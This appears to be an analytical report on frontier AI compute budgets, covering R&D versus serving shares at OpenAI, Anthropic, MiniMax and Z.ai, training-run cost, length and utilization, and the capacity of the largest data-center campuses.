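The best-known breakdown, by Epoch AI, starts from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure was "amortized", meaning that OpenAI spread the cost over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumes that the period was two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion. It adds this to the training figure to get $5 billion for R&D, because no outsider knows how OpenAI distinguishes training from research.

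Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs separately. It looked at the models that OpenAI released or announced between about the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025, to allow for the delay between training and release. GPT-4.5 was by far the most expensive. Epoch AI estimates that its training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale gives a cost of about $390 million. The low ends give $130 million and the high ends give $1.2 billion.

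Epoch AI estimated the FLOP for the other models, including GPT-4o, the video model Sora Turbo and the early reasoning models, then converted them to dollars. All the final runs together cost about $500 million, or 9.6% of the $5 billion. Adding the $1.8 billion for inference brings OpenAI's total to $6.8 billion, of which the final runs accounted for about 7%.

The share of R&D spending that went to final training runs doesn't depend much on how OpenAI spread its research costs over time. If it spread them over four years, R&D cost $7 billion and the final runs took 7% of that. If it counted the full cost in one year, the final runs took 12%. The cost of GPT-4.5 is a larger uncertainty. If GPT-4.5 cost $1.2 billion, it alone would have taken about a quarter of R&D spending.

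The investor documents also relied on projections for the last quarter of 2024, and the inference figure probably leaves out the chips that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) cites a later, higher estimate of $2.4 billion for inference and hosting. With that estimate, the final runs would still account for a little under 7% of the total.

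### MiniMax and Z.ai

One company in one year could be an exception, so Denain and Wu repeated the analysis for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their R&D computing costs. MiniMax spent $141 million in a year and Z.ai $216 million, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion.

To estimate what the final runs cost, Denain and Wu used the training compute of each released model and this formula:

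cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP/s × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Their standard chip is the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links to other chips and a 16-bit peak of about 9.9e14 FLOP/s. At 25% utilization and $2 an hour, a run of 1e24 FLOP takes 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million. Reinforcement learning costs more per FLOP because producing rollouts uses the chips less efficiently. At 5% utilization, 1e24 FLOP would cost $11 million. The article puts this utilization at 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix, so its cost estimates for reinforcement learning are particularly uncertain.

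Final training runs accounted for 12.3% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to 12.2%, which is too low because the calculation removes those models' final runs but still counts the experiments behind them.

Denain and Wu describe the $141 million as MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025, but Epoch AI's separate breakdown gives $142 million for only the last three of those four quarters. The two figures can't both be right unless they use different definitions of R&D computing. If the four-quarter total was higher, final runs took less than 22.6%.

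Despite these problems, all three companies seem to have spent most of their R&D computing on work other than the final training runs of released models. The low share that OpenAI spent on final runs in 2024 was probably not specific to a company of its size or to that year.

### Serving catches up at OpenAI

OpenAI's balance between R&D and inference, the computing used to serve users, changed quickly. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that in 2025 it spent $8.3 billion on R&D computing and about $8.8 billion on inference. The inference figure is 67% of OpenAI's $13.1 billion in revenue, the share left after a reported margin of 33%. Nearly half of this inference was for free users.

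Two other sources support the total. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, puts OpenAI's revenue at $13.07 billion, based on press reports of its audited accounts. The two computing costs add up to $17.1 billion, close to the $16.3 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing. Epoch AI concluded in September 2026 that OpenAI had split its 2025 computing about evenly between R&D and inference, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024.

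OpenAI's R&D spending grew by about two thirds in 2025, while its inference spending grew roughly four- or fivefold. A forecast that applied the 2024 split to 2025 would have overstated the computing available for R&D by about half.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's split moved in the other direction. Epoch AI's figures for 2025 draw on numbers that the news site The Information reported in December. Anthropic expected to spend $4.1 billion on training its models, which Epoch AI takes to mean all R&D computing. It also expected a gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion in revenue, which implies $2.7 billion for inference. R&D therefore accounts for about 60% of the $6.8 billion total.

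Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 for its planned stock market listing, provides more direct evidence. It doesn't give a simple breakdown of computing by purpose, but Tom's Hardware estimated one. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including at most $2.38 billion to serve paying customers and at most $640 million to serve free users. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and internal use. The same calculation for the first half of 2025 leaves 52%.

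The later accounts also make the older total of $6.8 billion more believable. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports that Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, so the third quarter cost about $9.9 billion. That was 382% more than a year earlier, which puts the third quarter of 2025 at about $2 billion. Subtracting this and the $2.33 billion for the first half of 2025 from the $6.8 billion total leaves around $2.4 billion for the last quarter, which is plausible because spending was rising quickly.

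The table brings these estimates together. "Serving" includes free users where the sources allow it.

| Developer and period | R&D compute ($ billion) | Serving ($ billion) | R&D share | Final runs as share of R&D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 74% | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 8.3 | 8.8 | 49% | Unknown |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 60% | Unknown |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 5.9 | At most 3.0 | At least 66% | Unknown |
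| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | 0.142 | 0.038 | 79% | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | 0.183 | 0.009 | 95% | 12.3% |

For MiniMax and Z.ai, the last column covers a slightly different period from the other columns. If each company split its computing between R&D and serving users the same way in both periods, final runs took about 18% of MiniMax's total computing and 12% of Z.ai's. Both could use so much of their computing for R&D because they had few users to serve.

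Anthropic's revenue was 14 times higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but the cost of serving paying customers was only 2.3 times higher. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports a similar gap for the second quarter, when revenue rose almost fifteenfold and total computing costs rose fourfold. Serving costs can grow more slowly than revenue if models become cheaper to run or customers pay more for each answer. Anthropic also couldn't serve everyone who wanted to buy, so the low serving cost partly reflects a shortage of chips.

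Serving users may have taken a larger share of Anthropic's computing in the third quarter than in the first half. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links the loss to $5 billion of short-term computing, about half of the quarter's computing bill, and Anthropic buys such capacity to meet excess demand. Revenue per dollar of computing fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to about $1.70. Either higher chip prices or a change in how Anthropic used its chips could explain the fall, and no published breakdown for the quarter distinguishes the two.

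### Does the equal-allocation argument fit?

The argument's prediction is reasonably accurate if "training" means all of R&D. At OpenAI in 2024, R&D took 74% of the computing budget, close to the predicted 80%. The share fell to 49% in 2025, which also fits the formula. R&D spending grew only 1.7-fold, which would have lowered the share to 62% if serving in 2025 had cost the same as R&D in 2024. Serving actually cost about 1.8 times that amount, which accounts for the rest of the fall.

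Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use (R&D) grew almost fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Serving in the first half of 2026 cost about 2.5 times as much as R&D had a year earlier. From these ratios, the formula gives an R&D share of 66%, which must match the actual share because the formula only rearranges the same numbers. Anthropic's R&D grew fast enough to outweigh its larger serving costs, while OpenAI's grew too slowly to do so.

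GPT-5 allows a more direct test of whether a developer spends comparable amounts on computing for R&D and for inference. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent about $4 billion on inference during the four months when GPT-5 was its main model. They attribute about 35% of OpenAI's 2025 R&D costs to the four months before GPT-5's release, which would be $2.9 billion of computing. The two amounts are within a factor of 1.5, but the match is only rough because earlier research also contributed to GPT-5 and some of the pre-release spending went to later models.

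GPT-4.5's final training run probably took about 6% of OpenAI's computing budget for 2024, while Epoch AI allowed 80% for a single run. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because a run can occupy many of a developer's chips for a few months and still use a small part of the year's total. But even after a large adjustment for timing, 80% is far too high as a typical value.

### Why a share of spending is not a share of FLOP

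All these breakdowns are in dollars, but the size of a run is measured in operations. Final runs usually get more FLOP per dollar than experiments, because engineers keep the chips busy during a long run, while research chips often sit idle between experiments or while someone fixes a failed one. Denain and Wu warn that R&D spending may therefore buy fewer operations than the dollar amount suggests.

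If final runs take 10% of R&D spending and run at 30% utilization, while everything else runs at 15%, the final runs perform 18% of the useful FLOP. With the same budget, they would perform 25% if the other work ran at 10% utilization.

Reinforcement learning can have the opposite effect, because a final run that consists largely of rollouts may have such low utilization that it performs fewer FLOP per dollar than a well-organized pretraining experiment. As reinforcement learning takes up more of the final run, the run's cost may rise faster than its size in FLOP.

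Differences in price distort the comparison too. If a developer spends half its budget on short-term capacity at three times the usual price, that half buys only a quarter of its chip-hours. If Anthropic bought short-term capacity to serve customers, its heavy spending on it in the third quarter of 2026 could therefore exaggerate how many chips were serving them. Anthropic also uses several kinds of chips, and a dollar may not buy the same number of FLOP on Amazon's Trainium as on Nvidia's GPUs.

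### Why GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's largest training run can shrink while its computing budget grows. Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that this had probably just happened. GPT-5, released that August, very likely used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5, released in February. Meanwhile, OpenAI's R&D computing budget was rising from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion, a figure later estimated at $8.3 billion.

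Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. New reinforcement-learning methods, which produced reasoning models, then made extra post-training much more useful. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and still get the same performance.

In its illustration, which uses round numbers, a model might need $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training with the older methods. With the newer ones, it could reach the same overall performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training, so the final run would cost $22 million instead of $202 million. These figures aren't estimates of what GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 cost, and the saving varies between tests of ability.

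Cheaper training doesn't fully explain OpenAI's decision, because the company could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 and obtained a still better model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, experiments and data to do so. Trying out reinforcement learning on a larger model takes more compute and time, because each rollout does. People also have to design many suitable tasks for the model to practice on. Competitors were putting pressure on OpenAI too, as Anthropic's models had been better at programming. A smaller model allowed OpenAI to release something sooner.

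The smaller model would also have been cheaper to serve to hundreds of millions of users. Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then used it to teach a smaller one. That would have kept serving costs down but made training more expensive.

If OpenAI's final training runs cost no more in 2025 than in 2024, they used about 6% of its R&D computing and 3% of its total computing. Nobody has published a full estimate for 2025, and OpenAI trained models other than GPT-5 that year. Still, the GPT-5 case is a reason not to assume that a developer's largest run grows in proportion to its computing capacity, even over a single year.

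Epoch AI expected the effect to be temporary. Post-training compute was growing perhaps tenfold every four months. At that rate, the $2 million post-training cost in its example would reach $20 million after four months, matching the cost of pretraining. Tripling post-training from there would double the cost of the whole run. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, though it said shortages of good data and training tasks could be harder to overcome.

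### Could a developer raise the share for one run?

Developers may put only a low share of their computing into final runs because there is a limit to how much they can usefully put into one. At the frontier, nobody knows in advance which methods will work at a larger scale. A developer that cut its experiments to make room for a larger run might spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model with the wrong method. If so, a good final run depends on experiments, and both have to grow together. OpenAI's difficulties with scaling up post-training fit this explanation well.

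If the limit comes from exploration, companies behind the frontier should be able to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can copy methods that others have already tested. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this. Anthropic has also accused the company of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models, which would have let it spend less on research. But Z.ai, also behind the frontier, had a share close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to support a conclusion, and most of the difference between MiniMax's share and the other two disappears when its video models are excluded.

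The other reading is that developers choose to give the largest training run a low share of their computing because experiments and serving users are currently worth more to them, and that they could raise that share for a few months. According to CNN Chile, Anthropic manages its computing as a single pool and assigns it wherever it is most productive. If a much larger run looked like the best use, the company could postpone other research to make room.

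GPT-4.5 gives some support to this view. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity rose from 103,000 H100e to 386,000 during 2024. If it grew at a steady rate, OpenAI had about 200,000 in mid-2024, when GPT-4.5 was probably training on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. The run would have used between a fifth and a half of that capacity. Although final runs took only 7% of OpenAI's spending that year, the company could evidently put a large part of its chips into one run and still continue its other research.

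Taking chips from users is harder to justify. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned almost $7 in revenue for each dollar it spent serving paying customers, and it had more demand than it could meet. Moving a billion dollars' worth of serving capacity to a training run might therefore have cost it several billion dollars in sales. The computing for a larger run would more likely come from R&D, which still had about two thirds of Anthropic's total.

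But R&D computing may not all be available for a final training run either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's core business plan as a bet on AI systems that help to develop their successors. Such systems need chips to run on and more chips for the experiments they propose. If they make experiments more productive, a developer has more reason to keep computing for R&D rather than give it all to a single run.

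The share of a developer's chips used for one training run seems to be limited by choice rather than by a fixed technical limit, at least for a run lasting a few months. There is little evidence that a developer couldn't use a much larger share, and OpenAI appears to have done so once, for GPT-4.5. The evidence doesn't establish that the resulting model would be worth the experiments it displaced. A larger run could also be expensive if the developer lacks enough data or training tasks for it.

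At the end of 2025, OpenAI's division of its chips could have changed the size of its largest training run about tenfold. A 100-day run at 30% utilization would use about 4.5e26 FLOP on 5% of its chips, a little less than Grok 4's training run. On half of its R&D chips, or about a quarter of the total, the run would use 2.2e27 FLOP. On all of its R&D chips it would use about 4.4e27 FLOP, but OpenAI would have to stop every other experiment for those 100 days.

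Raising a training run's share of the chips from 5% to 25% makes the run five times as large, which matches the yearly growth of frontier training runs since 2020. OpenAI could not repeat that increase the next year without more chips, because the run would need 125% of its capacity.

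## Run length, fleet growth and utilization

A developer that puts a quarter of its chips on one training run uses a quarter of its year's computing on it only if the run lasts all year. The run fraction is the share of the developer's chips in use for the run at one moment while it is under way. The annual share is the run's share of all the computing the developer's chips do in a year, so it also depends on how long the run lasts and how quickly the developer's fleet (all the chips it can use) is growing.

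### From run fraction to annual share

Suppose a run takes 80% of a developer's fleet for three months. If the fleet stays the same size, the run uses 80% of a quarter of the year's computing, or 20%. If the fleet grows fourfold over the year, it does much more work in the last quarter than in the first, and the timing of the run matters. A fleet that starts the year at size 1 has grown to 4^*t* after *t* years. A run that holds 80% of it from time *a* to time *b* has an annual share of

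0.8 × ∫ₐᵇ 4^*t* d*t* ÷ ∫₀¹ 4^*t* d*t* = 0.8 × (4^*b* − 4^*a*) / 3

This gives about 11% for a run in the first quarter and 31% for one in the last. Both runs have the same run fraction and length, but the later one is 2.8 times as large.

Epoch AI estimates roughly fourfold growth for OpenAI in 2024 and 2025. The table adds two slower cases. World capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI, which in November 2026 put the latest year's growth at 2.6 times.

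| Fleet growth over the year | Annual share of a first-quarter run | Annual share of a last-quarter run | Run fraction after nine months if the run adds no chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| 2.6× | 13% | 28% | 39% |
| 3.3× | 12% | 30% | 33% |
| 4× | 11% | 31% | 28% |

The last column describes a run that keeps the chips it started with. After nine months of fourfold annual growth, the fleet is 2.8 times larger, so a run that began on 80% of the chips holds 28%. Over the nine months, it performs 57% as much computation as a run that kept adding chips to stay at 80%. An estimate of a run fraction therefore needs a date. Multiplying the starting fraction by the average fleet would greatly overstate this run's computation.

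Epoch AI's middle estimate is that GPT-4.5 was trained on about 63,000 H100s for 122 days. That was about 30% of OpenAI's fleet in mid-2024, but only about 10% of the H100e-hours the company had that year.

### How long runs last

Epoch AI measured the length of 38 language models' training runs since 2020, each model among the five largest by training compute when it came out. Run length grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. A separate Epoch AI analysis, starting in 2018, found that the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the speed of each chip by 1.41 and training time by 1.53. Longer runs contributed about a third of the growth in training compute on a logarithmic scale.

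If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, the fivefold annual growth in frontier training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the largest company-owned systems between 2019 and 2025 had about ten times the performance that the largest runs needed, which is some reason to think developers had room to do this. The comparison left out the experiments that come before a final run, so not all of the extra capacity was available.

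Epoch AI expects training runs to reach an economic limit of about 8.6 months around May 2027. The 90% intervals are 6.1 to 14.2 months for the length and August 2025 to September 2029 for the date. If run length grows by a factor of 1.4 a year until then, a typical frontier run lasted about four and a half months in May 2025, which is consistent with the estimate of 90 to 165 days for GPT-4.5.

Run length may approach the limit more slowly than that. In a white paper written with EPRI, an electricity research institute, Epoch AI expects growth in run length to slow to 10–20% a year through 2030, because many runs already exceed 100 days and developers want to release new models quickly. A 100-day run that lengthened by 40% a year would reach 8.6 months in under three years, but at 15% a year it would take about seven years.

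### Where the nine-month limit comes from

A developer with a fixed release date can start training now or wait. Waiting gives it better chips and better methods but leaves less time to use them. Let *T* be the length of the run and *D* the deadline, so the run starts at *D* − *T*. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate *g*, the effective computing (operations weighted by how good the methods are) that a fixed budget buys is proportional to

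*T* × exp(*g*(*D* − *T*))

Because the deadline is fixed, the developer only has to maximize *T* × exp(−*gT*). The derivative is (1 − *gT*) × exp(−*gT*), which is zero when *T* = 1/*g*. For the longest worthwhile run to be nine months, or 0.75 years, *g* must be about 1.33. Since exp(1.33) is about 3.8, better chips and methods would together have to make training 3.8 times as productive for each year the start is delayed.

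Epoch AI's inputs give a limit close to this. It estimates that methods improve threefold a year and that the computing a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold, for a combined improvement of 4.05-fold a year. The natural logarithm of 4.05 is 1.40, and 1/1.40 of a year is 8.6 months. The estimate for methods is much less certain than the other. If methods improved only twofold a year, the limit would be 12 months, and if they improved sixfold, it would be less than six months.

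Training runs a few months shorter or longer than the optimum lose little effective computing. With Epoch AI's rates, a run of 4.3 months, half the optimum, gets 82% of the maximum effective computing, because it starts later and uses better methods. But it performs only 56% as many FLOP as the 8.6-month run. A developer in a hurry to release a model could therefore accept a much smaller run, measured in FLOP, without giving up much quality. The nine months is better read as a length that developers have little reason to exceed than as a target.

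### Adding chips or changing methods midway

The rule *T* = 1/*g* comes from *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022). The paper used slower rates of progress, with chips improving about 1.3-fold a year and methods 1.7-fold. It also covered growing budgets, which give a developer another reason to wait if it must buy all its chips at the start.

The table compares their results with the same calculations using Epoch AI's later rates. The last column uses the 2.4-fold annual rise in training costs cited in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* as the growth rate for budgets. The 8.6 months is the only updated figure that comes from Epoch AI itself.

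| What improves or grows over time | Fixed when the run starts | Limit with 2022 rates | Limit with later rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chips | 3.6 years | 3.3 years |
| Chips and methods | Both | 1.2 years | 8.6 months |
| Chips, methods and budget | All three | 6.5 months | 5.3 months |
| Chips, methods and budget | Methods only | 10.2 months | 6.9 months |

(The 2022 article's introduction still mentions a limit of less than three months, which apparently predates a correction to the third case.)

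A developer that can add chips midway has no reason to wait for a larger budget, since it can spend new money as it arrives. If methods didn't improve, the limit would return to 3.6 years. The limit in the last row, which Sevilla and colleagues added in May 2026, is much shorter because methods stay fixed during a run. A run that keeps gaining chips does most of its computation in the final months, so starting a little later loses little computation and gives the whole run better methods.

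The fourfold fleet from the earlier example leads to nearly the same answer. Suppose the run always holds the same fraction of the fleet and methods improve threefold a year, but the run can't adopt any of these improvements once it has begun. Call the growth rate of whatever is fixed at the start *a*, and the growth rate of whatever the run can adopt along the way *b*. The best length is then

*T* = ln(1 + *b*/*a*) / *b*

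With *a* = ln 3 and *b* = ln 4, the best length is 7.1 months. If developers could adopt half of the progress in methods during the run, the best length would rise to 9.4 months. If they could adopt all of it, they would gain nothing by waiting, and there would be no limit of this kind on run length.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows that a developer can change a lot during a run. The company trained Beam, an open-weight model, on Nvidia GB300 chips, with 21.9 days of pretraining and about four weeks of large-scale reinforcement learning. During the reinforcement learning, engineers moved the part of the system that updates the model through five chip configurations without losing progress. They changed the mix of tasks five times and introduced harder programming tasks when the run was 83% complete. They also restarted pretraining for its final fifth with a set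 of reliability fixes. But they kept the model's basic design, and adopting a better one usually requires a new run. Developers can probably adopt some improvements in methods midway through a run but not others, which favors a limit between the extremes.

The calculation also assumes the chips have no use after the run. In practice a developer can move them to its next model or to serving users, so it loses less by starting late on a large number of chips. Renting has a similar effect. Sevilla and colleagues accept that their model fails when a developer rents a small fraction of the available capacity, because the developer could wait and rent many chips just before the deadline. They did not study this case in depth because they were mainly interested in the largest runs. A developer that could rent enough chips for such a large run at short notice would have less reason to train for nine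 months.

They also answer the objection that developers don't work to fixed deadlines. If many companies start runs at different times, the most impressive model in any quarter should come from a company whose run was close to the best length. This competition would limit run length even if no company calculated the best length. The argument assumes that the model with the most effective computing wins, but a company that releases a slightly weaker model three months earlier may win more customers.

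### Utilization in pretraining

A long run on many chips can still be small if the chips are idle much of the time. Pretraining generally has the highest utilization because the whole text is available in advance, so the system can process many tokens at once. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilization for pretraining.

Beam shows how the losses accumulate. During steady operation, its pretraining reached 21% of the chips' 16-bit peak. After a restart, the system took a median of 34 minutes to return to 90% of its normal speed, which lowered the average to 18%. Steps that contributed to the final model took up 77% of the 21.9 days, and the rest went to crashes, repeated work and other uses of the cluster. Over the whole period, useful training therefore averaged about 14% of peak (18% × 77%).

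The model's size provides a check. Reflection AI pretrained Beam, which uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token, on 23.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3e24 FLOP. At their peak, the 6,144 chips could have performed 2.6e25 FLOP in 21.9 days, so overall utilization was about 13%. Against the 8-bit peak, which is about twice as high, utilization was between 6% and 7%. Counting the same chips in H100e and assuming the usual 30% utilization would have overestimated the run's compute more than fourfold.

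Older models had higher utilization. *CART* (2026) cites 46% for Google's PaLM and about 45% for Meta's Llama 2, both of which use all their parameters for every token. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few specialized groups of parameters. This saves FLOP, but the chips still have to store every group and pass tokens to one another.

*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) expresses this trade-off as a formula in which the ratio of two models' chip-hours equals the ratio of their FLOP multiplied by the inverse ratio of their useful FLOP per chip-hour. If a mixture-of-experts model needs a quarter of the FLOP to reach a given quality but does half as many useful FLOP per chip-hour, it takes half the chip-hours, which saves the developer money even though utilization is halved.

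Other causes can also keep utilization low. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports average utilization of 21% and a peak of 31% for a much smaller project on older A100 chips. When Beam moved on to training on long documents, measured utilization fell to 13.7% with texts of up to 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with texts of up to 512,000. Part of that fall comes from the measurement, because Reflection AI doesn't count the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text.

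The historical record doesn't justify assuming that utilization will improve steadily. Epoch AI estimated that it had risen about 1.1-fold a year, but the estimate was based on only 22 models and its uncertainty interval included zero growth. Beam was Reflection AI's first open-weight model, so more experienced developers may achieve higher utilization with similar designs.

Experiments usually achieve lower utilization than final runs because chips sit idle between experiments. The same may be true when AI agents do the research. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) tracked chip activity in six sessions run by one of OpenAI's models. Pretraining kept all four chips busy most consistently, while reinforcement learning used them in short bursts. These records cover only one session per task, and a busy chip may still be running far below its peak rate.

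### Utilization in reinforcement learning

Producing rollouts takes most of the time in reinforcement learning but a minority of the FLOP. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts about two FLOP per parameter per token for producing a rollout and six for learning from it, so rollouts use a quarter of the total, or a fifth if the developer also runs a second copy of the model for comparison. But *RollPacker* (2025) found that rollouts took about 70% of the time in each step, compared with 21% to 23% for learning. *History Rhymes* (2025) measured 84% to 91% for rollouts, and more than 95% when answers could run to 32,000 tokens or longer.

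Rollouts are slow because the model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chip must read the model's parameters from memory, and its arithmetic units wait for them to arrive. Answers also vary greatly in length, so chips that finish early sit idle if the system can't update the model until every answer in the batch is complete. In *History Rhymes*, the first chip to finish was idle for about 76% of the rollout phase. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) found that waiting for the slowest worker wasted about half of all chip time in one set of training steps.

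Reflection AI avoided much of this waiting by letting unfinished rollouts continue while it updated the model. Half of Beam's rollouts took less than about 12 minutes, but one in five training steps included at least one rollout that had taken more than six hours. The system also needed 3.9 to 5.4 chips producing rollouts for every chip used for training.

Denain and Wu estimate utilization in reinforcement learning at 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 10% and 3%. Timing data can help to judge between them. If learning runs at 30% utilization and performs three quarters of the FLOP, average utilization is about 9% when learning takes 22% of the time and 2% when it takes 5%. With Beam's ratio of chips, the average would be 6% to 8% if the learning chips ran at 30%, or 3% to 4% if they ran at the 13.7% measured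 in Beam's long-document training. These results fit the appendix better, especially for long answers, but they depend on assumed rates for the learning phase, and none comes from a leading developer's largest run.

The choice between the ranges hardly matters when reinforcement learning is a small part of a run. If reinforcement learning takes a fifth of the chip-hours and pretraining runs at 30% utilization, utilization for the whole run is 26% with the main text's midpoint and 25% with the appendix's. If reinforcement learning takes four fifths, the figures are 14% and 8.5%, so the same chips running for the same time would produce a run about 1.6 times as large with the main text's midpoint as with the appendix's.

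## How much of a run one campus can hold

A developer may want to give half its chips to one run but have no single site that holds that many. Unless it can link several sites, its largest run is limited by the number of chips it is willing to allocate or the number at its largest site, whichever is smaller.

### Buildings, clusters and campuses

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* reports that each building at the campus in Abilene, Texas, holds roughly 50,000 GPUs and needs 103 MW of IT power. The campus has eight of these buildings. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. A cluster is a set of chips on one fast network that can work on a single job. It can fill part of a building or a whole campus, and a campus can contain several clusters. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, SpaceX's stock market filing describes two clusters of 110,000 processors each at Colossus 2 in Memphis.

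The term "data center" can mean any of these. Epoch AI uses it for one or more buildings, usually less than 10 km apart, that share a chip owner or an operator, even if no network connects them. The largest data center by this definition may therefore not be the largest cluster.

Some projects cover a much larger area. Albergotti's *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* reported in October 2025 that Claude was running on a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, in a project spread over three states. According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, the head of Amazon's cloud business said that month that about 500,000 of the chips were in Indiana, so the project's largest campus held only about half of them.

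### Why developers prefer one site

Chips that train a model together have to exchange results, and some ways of dividing the work need far more exchanges than others. In data parallelism, each group of chips processes part of a batch, and the groups combine their results once per batch. In tensor parallelism, several chips share a single matrix multiplication and exchange partial results many times within each batch.

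Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer through optical fiber. If a batch needs 10,000 exchanges, one after another, the signals spend 0.05 seconds in transit over 1 km and 50 seconds over 1,000 km. The longer delay would be intolerable if the batch itself took 5 seconds to process. A method with one exchange per batch would lose only about 5 milliseconds over 1,000 km. Developers therefore keep the most demanding exchanges within a building or a campus. Microsoft gave its Fairwater data centers two stories to shorten the distances between chips, according to Converge Digest.

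A single site is also easier to engineer and keep reliable. Epoch AI points out that every long-distance link adds a possible point of failure, and that using several sites makes it harder to schedule work and save progress. The developer also has to deal with more local authorities and find skilled workers in more places.

One large site also supports a wider range of training methods than several distant ones, since any method that works across distant sites works on a single site, but not vice versa. If researchers discover a better training method that needs constant communication, a developer with its chips scattered across the country may be unable to use it at full scale.

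### The largest sites in operation

The largest site changed twice in the second half of 2026. In August, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 946 MW of IT power, just ahead of the Anthropic and Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana. By November 6, New Carlisle led with 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. A later update raised the figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW.

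The table uses that later update and ranks the sites by computing power. The last column assumes that every chip on the site works on one run for 100 days at 30% utilization.

| Site | Users | IT power (MW) | Million H100e | Largest 100-day run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 | 1.48 | 7.6e27 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 824 | 1.02 | 5.2e27 |
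| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 1,037 | 0.82 | 4.2e27 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 0.77 | 3.9e27 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | OpenAI and Microsoft (likely) | 636 | 0.77 | 3.9e27 |

A campus's power is a poor guide to its rank by computing capacity. New Carlisle has 26% more power than Abilene but 20% less computing capacity, because its Trainium2 chips provide fewer H100e per megawatt than Abilene's Nvidia Blackwell chips.

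Most of these figures come from satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers count the cooling units and fans, estimate how much heat they can remove, and calculate the IT power from that. They then infer the number of chips from the types the owner had recently acquired. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. New Carlisle and Colossus 2 were less than 10% apart in the November ranking, so their order could easily have been wrong.

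The dates when buildings start operating are also uncertain. New Carlisle has no obvious cooling equipment outside its buildings, so Epoch AI assumes that a building there starts operating about five months after its roof is complete. It allowed extra time for the last two buildings and estimates that they start in October 2026. Oracle said on September 10 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings at Abilene, or 618 MW. Epoch AI estimated a date of November 1 for the other two, based on the pace of earlier construction.

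Company announcements can also make a campus seem more complete than it is. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) describes the New Carlisle campus as "fully operational" in October 2025, yet only seven of the 30 buildings planned for the 2.2 GW site were running.

### Sites with several users

A developer may not have a whole campus to itself. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and Cursor, which makes programming tools. If other companies used a third of the chips, SpaceXAI's largest 100-day run there would fall from 7.6e27 to 5.0e27 FLOP, slightly less than OpenAI could do at Abilene. Outsiders usually can't make this correction because the contracts that divide a site are often secret.

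Even a developer that is the only user of a campus needs some chips to serve customers and run experiments, so the last column of the table is an upper limit. A developer is most likely to get close to that limit at a new site, before it moves other work there.

### The largest site as a share of a fleet

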